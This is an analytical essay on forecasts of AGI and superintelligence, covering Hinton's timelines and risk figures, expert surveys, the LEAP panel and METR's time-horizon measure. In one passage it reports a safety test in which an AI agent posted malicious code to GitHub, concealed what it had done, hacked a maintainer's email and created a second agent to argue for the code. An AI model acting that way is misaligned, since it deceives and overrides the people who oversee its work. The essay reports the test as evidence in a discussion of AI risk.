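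Hinton's published figure is also lower than his personal view. In a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024, he said he personally thought the existential risk was above 50 per cent, but quoted 10 to 20 per cent to take account of other people's opinions. Lowering an estimate because well-informed colleagues disagree is reasonable, but it means the published figure combines his view with theirs and is not independent evidence alongside their estimates.

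Hinton does not claim to have calculated the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In 2023 he told The Spectator that someone with very little understanding of what was going on should say 50 per cent. In April 2025 he told CBS News that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI taking over, but called this "just a wild guess". He had given the same range for extinction four months earlier. Both figures could be exact only if he thought that takeover would almost always lead to extinction.

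### Why he changed his mind

In his main argument, Hinton compares digital computers with brains. Hinton (2023) points out in the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers use a lot of energy but can run exactly the same model on different machines. Destroying one machine therefore does not destroy what the model has learned. A brain uses far less power, but its knowledge depends on the quirks of its own cells and is lost when they die.

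Identical copies of a model can also learn together. Suppose a thousand copies each study a different thousandth of a library. Each copy works out small changes to its weights. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from the whole library. People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher has to put her knowledge into sentences, and a pupil has to rebuild it from them. Hinton concludes, in Noema's summary, that digital computation is better suited to acquiring wide knowledge and will therefore one day prevail.

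The argument explains well how a model can know so much more than any person. It is less clear that sharing knowledge leads to better judgement, since a thousand copies would also share their mistakes. Companies also use this kind of sharing mainly in training, so the copies that serve customers learn little from each other. The argument gives no date beyond "one day", and it could have been made in 1990, when no computer could run a useful language model.

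The date came from Hinton's surprise at how fast language models were improving. He found that a chatbot could explain why jokes were funny and solve brain teasers. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* quotes him as saying, "That's way more reasoning than we thought these things could do". GPT-4, released in March 2023, strengthened this impression. According to Fortune (2023), researchers had long believed that neural networks needed much more time than people to absorb new knowledge, but Hinton noticed that GPT-4 could learn new things very quickly once it was trained. He called it "a new and better form of intelligence".

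Surprisingly fast progress is a good reason to move a forecast earlier, but it does not show how much earlier. A forecaster who had expected these abilities in 2035 and saw them in 2023 might subtract 12 years from every later date. Or he might conclude that explaining jokes was easier than he had thought and leave the later dates almost unchanged. Hinton has not explained how he arrived at 5 to 20 years.

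Hinton gave another reason at a conference in New York in May 2026. According to Lichtenberg, he argued that a language model can improve without much new data by looking for contradictions among its own beliefs. Suppose a model believes that a medicine is safe for children, that it contains aspirin, and that aspirin is unsafe for children. The model can reason from the last two beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts the first, and its developers can use the contradiction to train it. Hinton compared this with AlphaGo, which first copied expert players and then far surpassed them by generating its own games.

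The comparison works best in mathematics. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one. In mathematics, a proof-checker can settle that question as reliably as the rules settle a game of Go, but someone has to look at the label to settle the question about the medicine. Hinton's forecasts allow for this difference. He predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, but thought that matching Albert Einstein might take up to 20 years.

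The first of these predictions already looks cautious. Lichtenberg reports that on the morning of the talk an AI had settled a problem of Paul Erdős's using tools from a branch of mathematics that nobody had tried on it. Hinton considered this a landmark. Six months later, as Williams reported, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Because Alpöge steered the work, the proof does not quite show that AI has overtaken the best mathematicians, but it suggests that this may take much less than a decade.

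The critic Gary Marcus replied to Hinton's talk that AI researchers "are NOT creating beings", only interactive fiction trained to predict what real beings say. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That is doubtful, because Hinton's timeline depends only on what AI can do, and a system with no inner life could still prove theorems, write software or break into a computer.

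### The forecast about radiologists

Most of Hinton's forecasts about superintelligence cannot be checked yet, but a forecast he made about radiology in 2016 can. At a conference in Toronto, he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He said "People should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

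Hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later, and they still are ten years later. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016 while adopting many AI tools. Hinton told the newspaper by email that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

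This is a fair defence of part of what he said. AI has made progress at reading scans, and Fortune later said it showed signs of human-level skill in diagnosis. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and talk to other doctors, so a system can read images better than they do without replacing them. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast. He treated one task as the whole job, and a country that followed his advice would now be short of radiologists.

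Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists too soon, but he expected language models to reason much too late, so the radiology error does not justify adding a few years to all of his dates. In 2020, moving his forecast for language models later would have made it even less accurate. It is more useful to ask whether he is forecasting an ability or its effect on the world. His superintelligence forecast is about ability, so slow hiring decisions and cautious hospitals would not delay superintelligence.

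In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said of Hinton on a *New York Times* podcast that "all of his predictions have been wrong", and called the 10 to 20 per cent figure "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. Hinton said that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

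Huang is wrong to say "all". Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years from May 2023 does not begin until 2028, and someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance should expect humanity to have survived so far. Huang is right, though, that Hinton has not derived the 10 per cent figure from data. The comparison with a bus shows why a 10 per cent risk would be intolerable, but it assumes the number that Huang disputes, whereas the risk for buses is calculated by counting crashes.

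### 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Hinton told CNN that "a reasonable bet" was between five and 20 years, which CNN presented as a forecast for AGI. He had given the same range in May 2023, so the forecast had moved from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, and its geometric mean, 10 years out, had moved from 2033 to 2035. This delay is hard to reconcile with his view that AI was advancing faster than he had expected.

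His warnings became more urgent in the autumn of 2026. In a podcast interview on 6 October, reported in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that governments and companies might have only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety tests. He wants an approval process like the one for new medicines, in which a company must prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. A week later he told *The Guardian* that people were creating "alien beings" and "only have a couple of years to adapt to that".

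Hinton's October statements give deadlines for preparation and do not show that he expects superintelligence by 2028. If superintelligence is five years away, a government that needs three years to pass a law, hire inspectors and test its methods has to start within two. The deadline could also be two years away under a ten-year forecast, if the work is slow enough or if AI becomes dangerous before it is smarter than people.

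Huxiu also describes an exchange with GPT that may have affected Hinton's sense of how fast AI is progressing. He discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm, and GPT designed experiments, ran the code and gave him results in minutes, a cycle that would once have taken him about a week. Hinton still drew on decades of experience to choose the problem and interpret the results. The exchange is a small example of the feedback loop in the September paper he co-wrote on an intelligence explosion, and of the human work that could hold that loop back.

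He also seems to have raised his estimate of the risk. *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026) reports that he told *Newsnight* in October that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate for the risk of extinction within ten years. If the yearly chance is constant, a risk of 10 to 20 per cent over 30 years is only about 3 to 7 per cent over ten. But calling an estimate not unreasonable is a weaker statement than adopting it.

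### Paul Christiano's forecast and the Dublin summit

Much of the alarm that newspapers attributed to Hinton in November 2026 came from Paul Christiano. He founded the Alignment Research Center and earlier worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He went further at that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, though he gave no percentages. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

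As evidence, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the code was acceptable. The episode is good evidence that current models will deceive people to finish a task. It is much weaker evidence for when AI could take control of a society that is trying to prevent it, because that is far harder than deceiving one maintainer.

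Hinton gave his most recent timeline in his reaction to the lectures. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) takes his remarks from *The Telegraph* of 12 November. Hinton said he had been warning that AI would become smarter than people, maybe within 10 years, but that Christiano was now talking about maybe the next 18 months, which he found terrifying. Hinton did not say that he had adopted Christiano's shorter forecast.

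The Danish headline above this remark nevertheless reads, in translation, "Nobel Prize-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". Three years is the period in Christiano's forecast of a takeover. The headline presents a high risk as a certainty and a takeover as mass death, and attributes the altered forecast to Hinton.

Field reports that Hinton now considers superintelligence closer than he ever believed, but on the figures he has given, his central date has changed much less than his tone. Ten years from November 2026 is 2036, which is well before the median of 2044 implied by the Romanes Lecture but slightly after the 2033 implied by "5 to 20 years" in May 2023. "Maybe within 10 years" need not be a median, however, so he may well expect superintelligence sooner.

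On 13 November Hinton took this message to Dublin, where the leaders of the 27 European Union countries held their first summit on AI. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists him as one of two outside speakers, with Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. The agenda put competitiveness first, including how to catch up with the United States and China and fund European data centres. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reports his warning about what would happen if people could not control AI.

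A week later Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate humanity. Hinton said there was "a significant chance", without giving a number or a date, and that people could still do many things to prevent it. Kennedy adds that Hinton thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help. If he is right, a forecast of ten years may be too long.

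## Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has put similar questions to large numbers of AI researchers. It ran its most recent survey, of people who had published at top AI venues, in December 2024 and published the report in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

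The respondents still thought some abilities were decades away. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, one as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The respondents answered in the month OpenAI announced o3, 21 months before AI Impacts published the results, so their answers predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

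### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions in all four of its surveys to compare the answers over time. The most widely quoted forecast dates come from the October 2023 survey. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences and in one journal. After a trial in which it paid one group and not another, it offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 per cent. Each person saw a random part of the questionnaire, so each question had far fewer respondents.

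| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by about a year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the next 14 months. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, so a different mix of respondents may account for part of the change. The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) became nearly three decades later between 2016 and 2022, even though AI was improving. Some of that shift is probably noise, because a small change in how people answer can move such a distant date by decades.

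The researchers also gave earlier dates than before for most narrower abilities. AI Impacts reports that their forecast for fully automating the job of AI researcher became 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and that they came to expect AI to write a bestselling novel by about 2030. For these questions, a task is "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year if it chose to.

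Earlier surveys used similar terms for milestones that are easier to reach. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, defining HLMI as a machine that could do *most* human professions at least as well as a *typical* person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2040 to 2050. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and others asked machine-learning researchers about machines that could do almost every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. Müller and Bostrom set a lower bar, so the later date in the 2019 survey does not show that researchers had become more cautious.

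### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts tells respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks them to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. It also asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption.

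Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when it would be possible, for every occupation, to build machines that do the work to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, long before full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 but of FAOL only by 2037, with median dates of 2047 and 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so HLMI should bring FAOL with it, or very nearly. FAOL might even come first, because it excludes tasks that aren't part of any job and requires only that the machines could be built. A consistent forecaster would therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI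 by any date.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so the gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. The HLMI question was answered by 1,714 people and the FAOL question by 774. Differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain a gap this large, particularly as it has appeared in every survey. Something about the questions must be responsible, but Grace and colleagues say they do not know what.

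One possibility is that researchers picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". "Task" may bring to mind what AI benchmarks measure, such as translating a page or labelling a scan, while "occupation" suggests a whole job, which includes persuading colleagues, handling emergencies and taking responsibility. Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he treated a task as if it were the whole occupation. Strictly, "every task" includes persuading colleagues and handling emergencies, but respondents may not have thought of those.

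The order of the questions could explain why respondents give later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and asks respondents to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. People who answer the HLMI question don't get these questions first. Considering specific jobs may lead people to expect automation to take longer. If this is the main cause, the FAOL answers may be the more considered ones, although thinking about the hardest job just before answering could also lead people to give dates that are too late.

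Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed. This should make HLMI forecasts earlier, since respondents do not have to allow for wars or bans on research. But it could explain most of the 69-year gap only if researchers thought a long and severe disruption was very likely.

Some respondents may also have read more into FAOL than its definition includes, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody works. AI Impacts asked only what machines could be built to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Researchers answering a survey could misread the term in the same way as these forecasting specialists.

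AI Impacts could separate some of these causes by asking a random half of the FAOL group about full automation first and individual jobs afterwards. If the two halves gave similar dates, question order would not be the explanation.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also asks each question in two forms. Half the respondents give the years by which they expect a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. The other half give the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so the two forms should lead to the same forecast.

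People give later forecasts when asked for a probability than when asked for a date. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median answer of 30 per cent. If the yearly chance is constant, 30 per cent in 40 years implies a 50 per cent chance after about 78 years, nearly twice as long as the first group's answer.

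Neither form of the question is clearly better. Respondents asked when HLMI will become 90 per cent likely have to accept that it will, so a sceptic who thinks it may be impossible has no natural answer. If they are asked instead about the next 10, 20 and 40 years, sceptics can answer zero each time, but respondents may take those dates as a hint about the range that the organisers consider sensible. AI Impacts uses both forms and combines the answers to get its date of 2047.

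Answers to questions about risk can depend even more on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and others in which some people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Their probabilities of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

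### How a headline date is made

AI Impacts turns each respondent's three answers into a complete probability curve, averages the curves, and reports the date at which the average reaches 50 per cent. The survey's result, 2047, is therefore not necessarily a date that any respondent gave. Each individual curve is a gamma distribution, a type of curve often used for waiting times. It has two parameters, one for shape and one for scale, and a computer chooses the values that bring the curve closest to the three answers.

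Suppose three researchers answer at the end of 2025. Ines gives 2027, 2030 and 2037 as the years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. Karl gives 2032, 2045 and 2072, and Mei gives 2049, 2100 and 2199. Gamma curves with a shape of 2 fit all three people well:

$$F(t)=1-\left(1+\frac{t}{\theta}\right)e^{-t/\theta}$$

Here *t* is the number of years since the survey, and the scale θ is the person's median wait divided by 1.678. That makes θ about 3 for Ines, whose median wait is five years, about 12 for Karl, and about 45 for Mei.

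| By the end of | Ines | Karl | Mei | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 7% | 1% | 19% |
| 2035 | 85% | 21% | 2% | 36% |
| 2045 | 99% | 50% | 7% | 52% |
| 2060 | Over 99% | 79% | 19% | 66% |
| 2100 | Over 99% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

The average crosses 50 per cent early in 2044, so the headline would be "researchers expect HLMI by 2044". Averaging the three medians instead would give 2058, because Mei's date is much later than the other two. Taking the middle median would give 2045.

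Mei has little effect on the headline date. If she decided that HLMI would never happen, that date would move by only two years, to early 2046, while the average of the three medians would be undefined. She affects the late end of the forecast much more. The average probability does not reach 90 per cent until 2135, and if she answered "never" it could not rise above 67 per cent. A gamma curve cannot represent that answer because it always approaches 100 per cent, so the method assumes that every respondent expects HLMI at some point.

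The average also doesn't show how little the three agree. Nearly all of its 19 per cent chance of HLMI by 2030 comes from Ines, but that row of the table would have the same average if all three had each given 19 per cent.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the results depend on how the curves are fitted and combined, both of which require judgement. With the older method, he gets 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116. When he combines the answers to both questions, the median is 2073.

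That is 26 years later than the date most reports quote from the same survey. Combining the questions makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, since quoting only HLMI then ignores everyone who was asked about FAOL, but it makes less sense if the FAOL group was forecasting adoption. Either way, the choice of which question to report matters far more than the six-year difference between Adamczewski's date for FAOL and the published one.

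### What researchers expect after HLMI

AI Impacts asked some respondents what would follow if HLMI existed. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. If HLMI arrived in 2047, linear interpolation between those answers would give a 50 per cent chance of such machines by about 2071. AI Impacts counted machines that were vastly cheaper than people as well as those that were vastly more capable, so its standard is looser in that respect than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

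Respondents were divided over whether a feedback loop could make the gap short. AI Impacts presented the argument that AI would do nearly all research and development and, in under five years, make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Of 299 respondents, 29 per cent thought the argument likely to be broadly right, 24 per cent thought the chances about even, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. They answered before AI did much research of its own, so their views could be quite different now.

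### Who takes part

Most of the people AI Impacts invites do not reply, so the results would be misleading if those who expect AI soon were much more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some of the questions required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist.

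Grace's main replies are about who answered the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey included questions about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole group.

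This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the risk figure. It is weaker evidence about the dates, and it does not address Dietterich's complaint about the questions. AI Impacts found that people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did but were only 84 per cent as likely as average to respond, so a more representative sample might have given a date before 2047. Authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69 per cent of the average rate.

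### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, sometimes years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. Because many of the same people answer again, the institute can tell whether opinions have changed or only the sample has. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) compares the general public with experts who include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also has policy researchers, people from the AI industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events.

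Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers on AGI from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
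- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

If a good accountant charges $100 for a piece of work, the system may cost up to $500. At that cost, it would not qualify as HLMI or FAOL.

The median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

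The claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 80 per cent chance that the forecast's condition is met. Multiplying this by the 50 per cent conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same person.

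LEAP's experts gave a surprisingly late date for AGI. LEAP's AGI does not have to do physical work, may cost more than a person and may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, so in most respects it is easier to build than HLMI. Yet the experts put it about ten years later than AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI, even though they answered two and a half years afterwards, when AI was much better. The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, which may have affected the date. The definition also refers to "every" occupation, as FAOL's does, which may make people look for the hardest one.

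Another reason for delay is that more than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists, and the disputes of 2026 show that informed people can disagree about the same models for a long time. The institute uses a panel because no official body announces AGI, but some of the years in the forecast may be time spent arguing over whether AGI exists.

Asking about agreement has already caused one misunderstanding. In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each as the closest match. *Introducing LEAP* records that the average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, and that the institute first reported this as an ordinary probability but changed its report after criticism from a blogger called titotal. An expert who answers "23 per cent" might be sure that 23 members out of 100 will choose "rapid", which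 rules out a majority, or might think there is a 23 per cent chance that all 100 will choose it. The question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

The institute asked LEAP's experts to place AI in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average they gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. The last two add up to a 35 per cent chance that AI's effect by 2040 will be at least as great as agriculture's, whereas the experts gave AGI by 2039 a chance of about 20 per cent. The two forecasts are compatible if AI can transform society while still failing in a few occupations.

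The panel also answers questions about nearer events, such as when AI will succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Such questions will have definite answers within a few years, so the institute will be able to see which group forecasts better.

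### Whether researchers can forecast AI

Building AI and predicting when it will reach a given level are different skills. Few researchers practise forecasting or track how accurate their forecasts are. Forecasting HLMI also requires knowledge of work such as plumbing and nursing, in which a specialist in image recognition has no particular expertise.

AI Impacts concedes much of this. It says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It adds that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. It defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to guess anyway, because deciding whether to regulate a technology now or wait relies on a view of what is coming, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than an official's unstated one. The surveys are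 also good evidence that many of the people who build AI are not confident that it is safe, even if every date is wrong.

A group's average forecast can be more accurate than its members' forecasts, but only if some members guess too early and others too late. If three people misjudge a date by 20 years too early, 5 too late and 15 too late, the average is exactly right. Errors caused by a question's wording don't cancel out this way, because whatever made the FAOL group answer so much later than the HLMI group probably influenced many people in the same direction. Adding another thousand respondents would make the average more precise without removing the error.

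LEAP tests part of the objection by asking trained forecasters the same questions. Their median for AGI is only three years earlier than the experts', so the experts' late date does not seem to be due to a lack of forecasting training. Both groups could still be wrong, and according to Todd, superforecasters have underestimated recent progress in AI even more than the experts have.

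## Forecasts from trends, models and forecasting platforms

Forecasters who don't want to rely on experts' guesses can measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. To do this, they need a measure that rises steadily and an estimate of the level it must reach before AGI arrives. They have found some good measures, but have mostly had to guess that level.

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and forecast when somebody could afford that much. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. All the animal brains that ever lived performed about 10⁴¹. Even if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, going from the lower figure to the higher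 one would take 17 years. Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement and arrived at a median of about 2050, which she brought forward to about 2040 in 2022.

### METR's time horizon

Most trend forecasts now start from the tasks that AI can complete. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

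METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Leaving out failed attempts may make some hard tasks look shorter than they are. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own quality checks.

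An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

*P*(*t*) is an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on a three-hour task, 50 per cent on a 12-hour task and 20 per cent on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours.

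A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists 50% horizons for several leading models:

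| Model | Release | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because timing a person on a year-long task means paying that person for a year.

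METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. METR (2026) later switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. On the new figures, the horizon has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. The figures in the table show a similar rate. The horizon grew 180-fold, or about 7.5 doublings, in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4.7 months per doubling.

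Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Extending the line

If the doubling time *d* stays constant, the time until the horizon reaches a target is:

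$$t=d\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{present}}\right)$$

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Seven doublings would take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in September 2028 or June 2030.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
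|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work (160 hours) | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten years' work (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |

The main weakness of these forecasts is that nobody knows which horizon amounts to AGI. Two people who accept every measurement METR has published could still expect AGI almost five years apart, in June 2027 if one thinks a month is enough and trusts the faster trend, and in May 2032 if the other requires ten years and trusts the slower trend. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date by two more doublings on the curve above, because the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

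AGI may not correspond to any finite horizon. If an AI could do tasks of every length at least as reliably as people, its horizon would be infinite, and a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. Some forecasters therefore expect each doubling to take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, the seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. When METR compared curves in March 2025, a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but a small change in the doubling time would have been hard to detect that early.

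### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have answers that a program can check. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do in eight hours, without knowing the project or the people. METR warns that it doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

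The time horizon also depends on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Even within software, the horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be only about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the estimated horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore have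 a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and only five to eight hours on a company's own work. Those horizons are more than five doublings apart, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

AGI has to handle both kinds of work, so a forecaster can extend METR's trend line with some confidence and still be wrong by years about when AI could replace an employee.

### The AI Futures Model

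The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a computer model in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Its basic quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

The model has three stages:

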